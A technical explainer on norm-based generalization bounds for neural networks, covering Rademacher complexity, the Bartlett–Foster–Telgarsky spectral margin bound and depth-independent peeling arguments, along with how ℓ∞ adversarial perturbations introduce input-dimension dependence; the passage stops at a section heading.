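# Norm-based generalization bounds for neural networks and the dimension dependence that adversarial attacks add

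## Generalization gaps, norms and attacks: the terms needed

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a machine-learning model can do on new data than on its training data. Norm-based bounds for neural networks compute that limit from the sizes of the network's weight matrices and inputs, with little or no reference to the number of parameters. This is useful because modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, which can make bounds that count parameters trivial. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) and *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) prove the best-known bounds of this kind.

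Adversarial attacks make generalization harder. An attack changes an input slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Adversarial training, the usual defence, fits the model to attacked versions of the training data, but it works much better on that data than on test data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an image-recognition network that reached about 96% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, but only 47% on attacked test images. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that later methods cut the gap to about 20 percentage points. Norm-based theory offers one possible explanation for the gap, because an attack on every input coordinate can make bounds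 depend on the input dimension when they otherwise would not.

### The standard bound

Suppose that examples (x, y) are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, where x is an input with d coordinates and y is its label. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) between 0 and C measures the error in a function f's prediction. The population risk R(f) is the expected loss on a new example, which we can't observe because the distribution is unknown. We observe only the empirical risk Rₙ(f), the average loss on the n training examples. The generalization gap is the difference R(f) − Rₙ(f).

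If we fix f before seeing the data, the gap is easy to control, since an average of n independent bounded numbers usually lands within about C/√n of its mean. This argument fails for a trained f, because the algorithm picks f for doing well on these n examples, which makes the training loss a biased estimate. The standard solution is uniform convergence, a guarantee that holds for every function in a class F at once and so covers whichever one training picks.

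How strong such a guarantee can be depends on how rich the class is, and Rademacher complexity measures this richness. For a class G of real-valued functions and a sample z₁, …, zₙ, it is

Rad(G) = E sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ),

where the σᵢ are independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half, E averages over the signs, and "sup" is in effect the maximum. A class with a single function has complexity zero, because the signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1, since some member always matches the signs perfectly.

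Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, use a thought experiment to explain why random signs are related to test error. If we split the sample at random into two halves and, for a given f, subtract the average loss on one half from the average loss on the other, each example's loss enters the difference with a random sign. The signed sum therefore imitates a comparison between training and test data. Taking the supremum then selects the function for which this comparison looks worst.

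Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds from this quantity. In the form that Xiao and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2 Rad(ℓ∘F) + 3C √(log(2/δ) / 2n).

Here ℓ∘F is the class of functions that send (x, y) to ℓ(f(x), y), so the complexity term measures the class after the loss is applied. The last term comes from requiring the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. It is usually small, about 0.041 when n = 10,000, C = 1 and δ = 0.05.

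The bound holds for every f because the proof in Bandeira and colleagues bounds Φ, the largest value of R(f) − Rₙ(f) over the class. Replacing a single training example changes Φ by at most C/n. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of independent inputs that changes little when one input is replaced, so Φ concentrates around its mean.

To bound the mean of Φ, we use a second "ghost" sample of n examples from the same distribution. The population risk of f is its expected average loss on the ghost sample, so the mean of Φ is at most the expected supremum of the difference between the two sample averages. Swapping the i-th training example with the i-th ghost example leaves the distribution unchanged and flips the sign of the i-th term, so multiplying each term by a random sign doesn't change the expectation. Separating the two samples then gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity,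 which produces the factor 2. This complexity is an average over possible samples. Replacing it with the complexity of the actual sample requires a second use of McDiarmid's inequality, which is why the confidence term has a 3 in front and 2/δ inside.

The complexity does not greatly overestimate the gap of the worst function in the class. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, quote a companion inequality for classes of functions with values between −1 and 1 that contain −g whenever they contain g. The expected largest absolute gap in such a class is at least half of the average complexity minus 1/√n. Yin and colleagues likewise treat the complexity of the loss class as a tight measure of the rate of uniform convergence. But training might never choose the worst function. A large complexity therefore shows that a uniform guarantee must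 be weak, but not whether the trained network has a large gap.

### Margins, the ramp loss and contraction

A network that sorts inputs into several classes gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

M(f(x), y) = f(x)_y − max over j ≠ y of f(x)_j.

The margin is positive exactly when the prediction is right (ignoring ties). With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1 and a single score f(x), the margin is y·f(x).

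Simply counting mistakes gives a loss that jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin crosses zero, and a jump is awkward for the theory, since an arbitrarily small change in score can flip it. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope. For a margin t and a threshold γ > 0,

φ_γ(t) = 1 if t ≤ 0, 1 − t/γ if 0 < t < γ, and 0 if t ≥ γ.

Every mistake has a ramp loss of 1, so the expected ramp loss is at least the probability of error. The average ramp loss on the training set is at most the fraction of training examples with margin γ or less. A bound on the expected ramp loss therefore also bounds the probability of error, but replacing the training loss with this fraction counts correctly classified examples with small margins as errors.

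The slope of the ramp is also what connects scores to losses. A function φ is κ-Lipschitz if |φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ κ|s − t| for all s and t, and the ramp loss is (1/γ)-Lipschitz. The contraction inequality, which textbooks usually credit to Talagrand or to Ledoux and Talagrand, states that

Rad(φ∘F) ≤ κ · Rad(F).

So it is enough to bound the complexity of the raw scores and multiply by κ. Bandeira and colleagues prove a version that allows a different κ-Lipschitz function for each example, which matters because the loss depends on the label.

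Their proof removes φ from one example at a time. With all the signs except the last held fixed, averaging over the last sign gives half the supremum, over pairs of functions f and g, of an expression containing φ(f(xₙ)) − φ(g(xₙ)). That difference is at most κ|f(xₙ) − g(xₙ)|. Since f and g can be swapped, the absolute value can be dropped, which leaves the same expression with κ times the raw score in place of φ. The proof then repeats this step for the other n − 1 examples.

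When the supremum contains an absolute value or a norm, contraction introduces an additional factor of 2, which Golowich and colleagues describe as generally unavoidable. For deep networks, a proof that applies contraction once per layer can therefore accumulate a factor exponential in depth.

Contraction gives only upper bounds on the complexity of the loss class. For example, if the functions in a class can reach any margin between γ and 100γ independently on each training example, the complexity of the margins is 49.5γ, since the best choice is 100γ when the random sign is +1 and γ when it is −1. But the ramp loss is 0 at all of these margins, so the complexity of the loss class is 0. A lower bound on the complexity of the scores therefore does not by itself imply one for the losses.

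### Vector norms and the linear case

Norm-based bounds depend heavily on how size is measured. For a vector v with d coordinates, the ℓ1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value. For (3, −4) they equal 7, 5 and 4. In general ‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁, and each norm can be up to √d times the one before it. The all-ones vector reaches this limit at both steps, with ℓ∞ norm 1, ℓ2 norm √d and ℓ1 norm d.

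Every norm has a dual norm. The dual norm of v is the largest inner product ⟨w, v⟩ over all vectors w whose original norm is at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, because the best w is the unit vector in the direction of v, which gives ‖v‖₂. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other. If every coordinate of w must lie between −1 and 1, the best w has coordinates of 1 or −1 that match the signs of v's coordinates, and the inner product is ‖v‖₁. More generally, the ℓp norm has ℓq as its dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

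These definitions are enough to work out the simplest case completely. Let F contain the linear functions x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, and let every training input satisfy ‖xᵢ‖₂ ≤ B. No loss applies yet. Because the inner product is linear, the signed sum moves inside it:

Rad(F) = (1/n) E sup over ‖w‖₂ ≤ W of ⟨w, Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ⟩ = (W/n) E ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖₂.

The second equality is duality: the best w has length W and points along the sum. The mean of a non-negative quantity is at most the square root of its mean square (Jensen's inequality), so

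Rad(F) ≤ (W/n) √( E ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖₂² ).

Expanding the square produces terms σᵢσⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. For i ≠ j the signs are independent with mean zero, so these terms vanish on average. For i = j the signs square to 1. What survives is Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖₂², which is at most nB², and therefore

Rad(F) ≤ (W/n) √(nB²) = WB/√n.

The sum Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ is a random walk with n steps of length at most B. It typically ends within about B√n of its start, although it could end as far as nB away if every step pointed in the same direction. The B√n bound doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so with W = 1, B = 10 and n = 10,000, the complexity is at most WB/√n = 10/100 = 0.1 whether the inputs have ten coordinates or ten million.

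Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is smaller than this upper bound by only a factor of √2. If every input has length exactly 10, the complexity in the example therefore lies between about 0.071 and 0.1.

The bound is dimension-free only in the sense that it has no explicit dimension dependence. No factor of d appears in the formula, but B can grow with d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values. If each lies between 0 and 1, the image's Euclidean length can be as large as √3,072, or about 55, and with W = 1 the bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.55. In practice, the effect of dimension depends on how the length of the data changes with d.

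Constraining the weights in another norm also changes the norm that measures the data. With ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, duality replaces the length of the random walk with its largest coordinate in absolute value. Awasthi and colleagues give a bound for this case with a factor of √(2 log(2d)), which grows much more slowly than any positive power of d, and show that some logarithmic dependence on d is unavoidable in general.

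Putting the linear result together with contraction and the ramp loss gives a complete margin bound for two-class linear classifiers. For a threshold γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier satisfies

probability of error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + 2WB/(γ√n) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

In the running example, γ = 1 gives a middle term of 0.2. If every training margin exceeds 1, the error probability is at most about 0.24 at 95% confidence. With γ = 0.2, the middle term is 1, and the bound is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. Scaling up the weights does not help because the middle term depends on the ratio W/γ, and doubling w doubles both the margins and the required W.

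### Matrix norms for networks

A neural network of depth L alternates L weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function:

f(x) = A_L ρ(A_{L−1} ρ(… ρ(A₁x) …)).

The usual choice for ρ is the ReLU, which replaces negative coordinates with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each row of a matrix holds the incoming weights of one neuron. The width h is the largest dimension of any of the matrices. Golowich and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues include the input dimension of A₁, so h is at least d. A bound with a factor of h can therefore include a factor of d even when d does not appear in the formula.

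With matrices in place of a single weight vector, W needs a replacement, and there are several candidates.

| Norm of a matrix A | Definition | Value for the h × h identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | largest factor by which A stretches a vector's Euclidean length | 1 |
| Frobenius | square root of the sum of the squared entries | √h |
| (2,1) | sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows | h |

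The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, which is never larger than the (2,1) norm. All of them agree when A has only one non-zero row. They can also be far apart: for the identity matrix with h = 1,000 they are 1, about 32 and 1,000. So a bound without any explicit h may still grow with width through the norm it uses. (Papers that define the (2,1) norm by columns, as Bartlett and colleagues do, apply it to the transposed matrix, which comes to the same thing.)

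The spectral norm of a linear layer is its Lipschitz constant, and the ReLU is 1-Lipschitz. The product of the layers' spectral norms therefore limits how far the network's output can move, in Euclidean distance, per unit of Euclidean movement in the input (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). This product is only an upper limit, since the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next one stretches most.

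### The attack and the robust gap

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε replaces x with any x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. For an image, this means changing every colour value by up to ε. In the setting of Yin and colleagues the attacker sees the finished model and chooses the x′ that maximizes the loss. The worst-case loss is

ℓ̃(f(x), y) = max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), y).

The expected robust loss on a fresh example is the robust population risk, the average robust loss over the training set is the robust empirical risk, and the first minus the second is the robust generalization gap. A small robust gap does not imply robustness. For example, a model that ignores its input has a small gap and the same loss with and without the attack, but it is useless.

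The worst-case loss still lies between 0 and C, so the standard bound carries over word for word, with Rad(ℓ̃∘F) in place of Rad(ℓ∘F). This is the adversarial Rademacher complexity with the loss applied. Many proofs work with a version before the loss. For two classes and a loss φ(y·f(x)) that never rises as the margin grows, the attacker's best move is to make the margin as small as possible, so the relevant class consists of the functions

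(x, y) ↦ min over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of y·f(x′).

If φ is κ-Lipschitz, contraction bounds the complexity with the loss by κ times the complexity without it.

The robust bound is easy to state, but its complexity term is much harder to compute. Without an attack, the training inputs are the same for every f in the class. Under attack, the worst-case input x′ depends on f, so the effective sample changes with the function. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) identifies the inner maximum as the reason the adversarial complexity of deep networks is difficult to bound.

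The dimension matters because the attack limits each coordinate separately, while the bounds above measure inputs by Euclidean length. If the attacker moves all d coordinates by the full ε, the perturbation has Euclidean length √(dε²) = ε√d. For CIFAR-10, d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and a common attack size is ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for colour values. The length is then 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74. At the same ε, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels allows a perturbation of length 12.2.

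This conversion is common in work on provable defences. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes how a guarantee against every Euclidean perturbation of length ε√d also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε. The Euclidean guarantee is much stronger than necessary, because the Euclidean ball is far larger than the cube it has to contain. For example, a ball of radius 1.74 includes a change of 1.74 to a single colour value, even though colour values only range from 0 to 1.

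How much the factor √d matters depends on how the Euclidean length of the inputs changes with d. If colour values stay between 0 and 1, the length of an image can also grow like √d, and the perturbation remains a roughly constant fraction of it. If the inputs keep a fixed length as d grows, the perturbation eventually becomes longer than the input.

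## 2017: a margin bound built on spectral norms

Early generalization bounds for neural networks depended on the number of parameters. They used the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. With VC dimension V and n training examples, the generalization gap is at most about √(V/n), so the bound is useful only when n is much larger than V. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, put V at about L²h² for ReLU networks with L layers and h neurons per layer, ignoring logarithms. With three layers, 1,000 neurons per layer and 50,000 training examples, √(V/n) is about 13, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

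Networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights, and Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important…*, offered an explanation. He studied sigmoid networks, in which each neuron passes its weighted input through a smooth, bounded function. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to at most A. Then the probability of error exceeds the fraction of training examples without a clear margin by at most about

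(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(log d / n),

where c is a constant. The number of neurons doesn't appear at all. But the exponent is 6 for three layers and 55 for ten, so the bound is only small for shallow networks or very small weights. It also needs bounded neurons, which excludes the ReLU.

### Networks that fit random labels

Parameter counting became much harder to defend in 2016, when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues published *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Without regularization, its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, which is chance level for ten classes.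 A small AlexNet fitted 99.82% of the random labels. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

This comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly, with random labels in place of random signs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the unrestricted class is about 1, its largest possible value. The same problem affects any bound that depends only on the architecture and the inputs, because such a bound has the same value for true and random labels. Since the gap on random labels is about 90 percentage points, a valid bound of this kind must be at least about 0.9 for the true labels too.

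Penalizing large weights (weight decay) didn't solve this either. Inception still fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay on, although AlexNet failed to converge. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) describes the natural response, applying uniform convergence only to the smaller class of networks that training reaches. This requires a property of the trained weights that is small when the labels are real and large when they are random.

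### The theorem

The property that Bartlett and colleagues proposed is the spectral complexity. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of the i-th weight matrix Aᵢ. Choose a reference matrix Mᵢ for each layer before seeing the data, and let bᵢ be the (2,1) norm of Aᵢ − Mᵢ. The spectral complexity is

R = s₁s₂⋯s_L · ( Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared Euclidean lengths of the training inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network and every margin threshold γ > 0 satisfy

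probability of error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ R ln(h) / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where Õ hides constants and further logarithms.

If every input has length at most B, then ‖X‖ is at most B√n, so the main term is at most BR/(γ√n) times logarithmic factors. This has the same form as the bound for linear classifiers, with R in place of the weight norm W. For a single layer with one row and M = 0, R equals the length of the weight vector, so the theorem recovers the linear result up to constants and logarithmic factors.

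The product s₁s₂⋯s_L is the previous section's upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. It is exponential in depth unless the spectral norms are close to 1. For example, ten layers with spectral norm 2 contribute a factor of 1,024. Golowich and colleagues soon criticized this dependence on depth.

The other factor in R is a correction that adds up over layers. With M = 0, each ratio bᵢ/sᵢ lies between 1 (for a matrix with a single non-zero row) and h (for the identity matrix). If all L ratios equal r, the correction is L^(3/2)·r. The bound can therefore still depend on depth and width through R, even though h appears explicitly only inside a logarithm.

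The reference matrices help when we know in advance roughly what the layers will look like. In a residual network, where each layer makes a small change to its input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest setting Mᵢ to the identity. The layer then contributes its distance from the identity, which may be tiny, whereas Mᵢ = 0 would give a ratio of about h. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) instead use the random initialization when they evaluate the bound in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. The choice of Mᵢ doesn't affect the product, which still uses the spectral norms of the full matrices.

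The theorem holds for every γ at once, so we can choose the threshold after training, which the linear bound did not allow.

### Covering one layer

The proof bounds a covering number, which is the smallest number of points such that every point of a set lies within distance ε of one of them. Here each point is the table of a network's outputs on the n training inputs, and the distance between two tables is Euclidean.

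The argument starts with a single layer, whose inputs are the rows of an n × d matrix X. With weight matrix A, the layer outputs XAᵀ, which has one column per neuron. The set to cover consists of the matrices XAᵀ for every A with (2,1) norm at most b.

The main tool is Maurey's sparsification lemma, which Bartlett had already used in 1996. It applies to a vector U that is a weighted sum of building blocks of length at most 1, with positive weights that add up to β. If we draw k blocks at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and multiply their average by β, the result equals U on average, and its mean squared distance from U is at most β²/k. At least one draw must have a squared distance no larger than the mean, so some combination of k blocks lies within β/√k of U. If there are N blocks, there are at most N^k such combinations. They form a cover at scale ε once k is at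 least β²/ε², and the logarithm of the cover's size is at most k ln N.

For a layer, each building block takes the column of X for one input coordinate, rescales it to length 1, gives it a sign, and places it in the output column of one neuron. There are at most 2h² such blocks. The weight on a block is the size of one entry of A times the length of the corresponding column of X. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights for one neuron add up to at most the length of its row times ‖X‖. Summing over neurons turns the row lengths into the (2,1) norm, so β is at most b‖X‖ and

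ln(covering number) ≤ ⌈b²‖X‖²/ε²⌉ · ln(2h²).

This calculation shows why the (2,1) norm keeps width out of the bound, except in a logarithm. Width affects how many blocks there are to choose from, but not how many we need. For example, if b‖X‖/ε = 10, we need 100 blocks, and doubling the width h from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the logarithm of the covering number only from about 1,450 to about 1,590.

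If we limited the Frobenius norm instead, the row lengths could add up to √h times that norm, and the number of blocks would grow by a factor of h. When all rows have about the same length, the (2,1) norm is also about √h times the Frobenius norm, so the number of blocks still depends on the width through b. Limiting the (2,1) norm mainly helps in layers where a few neurons hold most of the weight.

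Reference matrices don't make the cover any larger at this step, because we can cover X(A − M)ᵀ and then add the fixed matrix XMᵀ to every element of the cover.

### From one layer to the whole network

Bartlett and colleagues cover a network layer by layer. They cover the first layer's outputs at scale ε₁ and apply the ReLU to each element of the cover. They then use each result as the input to the second layer, cover that layer's outputs at scale ε₂, and continue through the remaining layers. The cover sizes multiply across layers, so their logarithms add.

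The errors also accumulate across layers. Because the ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, layer i multiplies any error it receives by at most sᵢ, then adds a new error of at most εᵢ. An error introduced at layer i therefore grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of all later layers before it reaches the output. The input to layer i has norm at most ‖X‖ times the product of the spectral norms of all earlier layers, and this bound determines how many elements we need in the cover for that layer.

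It remains to divide the total error ε among the layers. Let layer i account for a share αᵢ of the error at the output, with shares that add up to 1. The logarithm of the covering number is then at most

(‖X‖² ln(2h²)/ε²) · (s₁s₂⋯s_L)² · Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)²/αᵢ².

The last sum is smallest when αᵢ is proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), and it then equals (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))³. The unusual exponents in R come from this step. The whole expression becomes ‖X‖²R² ln(2h²)/ε².

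The last stage uses the covering number to bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks with the loss applied. The ramp loss of the margin changes by at most 2/γ times the change in the network's scores, so the bound on the logarithm of the covering number is multiplied by 4/γ² for the loss class. Working with the loss directly also avoids an explicit dependence on the number of classes. Earlier proofs handled each class score separately, so their bounds included a factor equal to the square root of that number.

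For a finite set of N vectors of length at most a, the expected largest signed sum is at most a√(2 ln N). Dudley's entropy integral applies this bound to covers at many scales, because a single fine cover has too many elements and a single coarse one leaves too much error. It starts with a coarse approximation of each function and adds a series of corrections, each about half the size of the one before. The finer covers have more elements, but their corrections are shorter. Summing over scales gives an integral of the square root of the log covering number, divided by n. That square root is proportional to 1/ε here, so the integral contributes only a factor of about ln n.

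For limits on the norms that we fix in advance, the main term with its constants is

72 ln(2h) ln(n) · ‖X‖R/(γn).

To cover networks whose norms we only learn after training, the proof applies this result to a grid of possible norm limits and divides δ among them. This raises the constant to 144 and adds small amounts to the norms.

### A toy network

Consider a three-layer network trained on n = 50,000 examples. Its two hidden matrices each have spectral norm 2, Frobenius norm 5 and (2,1) norm 20. The output layer has a single row of length 2, so all three of its norms are 2. The inputs have length at most B = 10, and we set γ = 10 and M = 0.

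- The product of the spectral norms is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
- The ratios bᵢ/sᵢ are 10, 10 and 1. Raised to the power 2/3, they add up to 4.64 + 4.64 + 1 = 10.28, and 10.28^(3/2) is about 33.
- The spectral complexity R is therefore about 8 × 33 = 264.
- The main term before constants and logarithms is BR/(γ√n) = 264/223.6, or about 1.18.

The bound therefore guarantees nothing. With h = 1,000, the constants and logarithms multiply the main term by about 5,900, which brings the full expression to roughly 7,000. It would fall below 1 only with about 20 trillion examples. A proof for networks with a single output could save a factor of 2.

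A larger margin would not make the guarantee useful either. The network's output is 0 at x = 0 and its Lipschitz constant is at most 8, so no input of length 10 can have a margin above 80. Even if every training example reached that limit, the main term would be about 0.15 without constants and logarithms, and nearly 900 with them included.

The bound still improves on parameter counting, which gave a corresponding figure of about 13. But the improvement depends on structure in the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that norm-based bounds of this kind can't be expected to beat the VC bound for unstructured random matrices. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, so the toy network's numbers are not unusually bad.

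Neyshabur and colleagues derived a similar bound with a much shorter proof. They used the PAC-Bayesian framework, which bounds the error of a network with random noise in its weights. The penalty depends on how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from a "prior" distribution chosen before seeing the data, and more noise makes it smaller. If the noise is unlikely to change any score by as much as γ/4, the guarantee also holds for the network without noise. The spectral norms limit how much noise can be added under this condition. Without constants and logarithms, the main term of the resulting bound is BL√h · s₁s₂⋯s_L · √(Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_F²/sᵢ²) / (γ√n), where ‖Aᵢ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. For the toy network with h = 1,000, this is about 12.5, compared with 1.18 for the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Bartlett and colleagues originally used the sum of all absolute entries instead of the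 (2,1) norm, and either bound could then be the smaller one. With the (2,1) norm, their bound is never larger apart from logarithms, as Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge.

### The lower bound

How much of R is necessary? Bartlett and colleagues answer only part of this question. They show that the class of ReLU networks with s₁s₂⋯s_L ≤ r has a Rademacher complexity, before the loss, of at least a constant times r‖X‖/n. (The inequality printed in the paper leaves out the 1/n.)

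The proof shows that the network class contains linear functions. A network can compute ⟨a, x⟩ with two first-layer neurons that have weights a and −a. After the ReLU, one holds the positive part of ⟨a, x⟩ and the other holds the negative part. The middle layers copy these two numbers, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because neither is negative. The output layer subtracts the second from the first to recover ⟨a, x⟩. The first layer has spectral norm √2·‖a‖₂, the middle layers have norm 1, and the last has norm √2. The product is 2‖a‖₂, so the class contains every linear function with weight norm up to r/2. The complexity of the class is therefore at least that of these linear functions, which is known up to a factor of √2.

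The toy class, for example, contains all linear functions with weight norm up to 4. If every input has length 10, the complexity of the class's scores is at least about 0.13. The upper bound for the same scores is BR/√n, or about 11.8, before constants and logarithms. The two differ by a factor of more than 90, mostly because of the correction factor of 33, which has no counterpart in the lower bound. So some dependence on the spectral norms is unavoidable for this class, but the correction factor may not be. Yin and colleagues later reused the lower bound for networks under attack.

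Because of the ReLU, the product of the norms can't be replaced by the norm of the product A_L⋯A₁, which is often much smaller. For example, a network with a single input x, two hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1, and an output layer that adds them computes |x|, even though its matrix product is 0.

### What the bound tracked in AlexNet

Bartlett and colleagues used the theorem to compare training runs rather than to certify a network. They trained essentially AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes of images). They removed all regularization and used plain stochastic gradient descent with the same settings throughout.

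On CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms correlated closely with the excess risk (test error minus training error) during training, with both true and random labels, while the Euclidean norm of all the weights did not. But the product kept growing after the excess risk had levelled off. Dividing it by the margins removed this growth. Because the plot rescales the curves to make the two for random labels meet, it is evidence about their shape, not the size of the bound.

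Margins need the opposite correction, because scaling up the weights enlarges a network's margins just as it enlarges a linear classifier's. Nagarajan points out that a bound using raw margins could therefore "prove" perfect generalization for any network that fits its training set. The scaling also helps explain why the raw margins on CIFAR-10 looked similar for true and random labels at the end of training.

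Bartlett and colleagues instead divided each margin by R‖X‖/n, the quantity in the theorem without its logarithms. The distributions for true and random labels then separated clearly, with smaller normalized margins for random labels. The other comparisons mostly matched the difficulty of the tasks:

| Training data | Normalized margins |
|---|---|
| MNIST, true labels | far larger than for CIFAR-10 with true labels |
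| MNIST, random labels | slightly smaller than for CIFAR-10 with random labels |
| CIFAR-100, true labels | about the same as for CIFAR-10 with random labels |

The CIFAR-100 result, which may look odd, is consistent with the network's large test error on that dataset. The normalized margins settled during training while the weights kept growing, and weight decay did not visibly change the margins.

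These experiments are good evidence that spectral norms and margins together capture something about how hard a task is, but weaker evidence for the exact form of R. The plots used the earlier version of the bound, with the sum of absolute entries, and switching to the (2,1) or Frobenius norm made a negligible difference. This suggests that the results depend mostly on the product of spectral norms and the margins. The experiments also cover only one architecture.

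Bartlett and colleagues also made one observation about adversarial examples. Adding uniform random noise at scale 0.15 changed the predicted label in 5.86% of cases for the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, and in 0.04% of cases for high-margin images. Random noise is a much easier test than a worst-case attack. They asked whether their bounds could suggest a defence against attacks, but did not propose one.

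## 2018: removing the dependence on depth and width

The correction factor in the 2017 bound is at least L^(3/2). Even if the product of spectral norms, the input length and the margin all equal 1, the main term exceeds 1 once L is greater than n^(1/3), which is about 37 layers for 50,000 examples.

Golowich and colleagues argue that depth can't always hurt generalization this much. Their example is a network with one neuron per layer, where the first layer has a weight vector w₁ and the others have single weights w₂, …, w_L. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so if the later weights are positive, the network computes the same function as a single neuron whose weight vector has length ‖w₁‖₂·w₂⋯w_L. If one of them is negative, the network always outputs 0. A hundred such layers are no harder to learn than one, and a good bound should reflect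 this.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Their proof improves on an older one in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015). That paper used a technique called peeling, which bounds the complexity of a deep network in terms of the complexity of a network with one fewer layer, and repeats this step down to the inputs.

Take a network with a single output, and let Fᵢ be a limit on the Frobenius norm of the i-th weight matrix. The last matrix is a single row, so duality works as it did for linear functions. The largest signed sum is F_L times the Euclidean length of

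Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(A_{L−1}u(xᵢ)),

where u(x) is the vector that reaches layer L−1.

Each neuron in that layer supplies one coordinate of this vector. Because of the ReLU's scaling property, a neuron with weights w contributes ‖w‖₂² times what it would contribute if its weight vector had length 1. The squared length of the whole vector is therefore a weighted sum over neurons, and the weights add up to at most F_{L−1}². Such a sum is largest when the best neuron gets everything, which leaves

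F_{L−1} · |Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(⟨w, u(xᵢ)⟩)|

for one vector w of length 1. This is also where the width drops out, since the supremum only ever uses one neuron.

The contraction inequality now removes the ReLU, but the absolute value makes it cost a factor of 2. After L−1 repetitions, only the random walk Σᵢσᵢxᵢ remains, and

Rad(F) ≤ 2^(L−1) · PB/√n, where P = F₁F₂⋯F_L.

The factor of 2 arises because the ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. With an antisymmetric activation such as tanh, replacing w by −w flips the sign of the whole sum, so the absolute value makes no difference and contraction adds no factor of 2. Neyshabur and colleagues prove a bound without the exponential factor for such activations, with a limit on the ℓ1 norm of each neuron's weights, but it doesn't apply to the ReLU.

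They also worked out which norms give a bound that doesn't depend on width. They measure each neuron's incoming weights in an ℓp norm, then combine these norms across each layer in an ℓq norm. The bound is independent of width when 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1, which the Frobenius norm (p = q = 2) satisfies with equality.

Limiting the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights separately (p = 2, q = ∞) does not remove the dependence on width. Suppose we replace a neuron with h identical copies and add a neuron above them that averages their outputs with weights 1/h. The function and the largest weight length among the copies stay the same, but the averaging neuron's weights have length only 1/√h. This lowers the product of the norms by a factor of √h, and we can repeat it at the next layer. With enough neurons, a class with an arbitrarily small norm limit can therefore fit arbitrarily many points. This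 doesn't work under the Frobenius norm, because the h copies raise the norm of their own layer by a factor of √h.

### Taking the logarithm of 2^L

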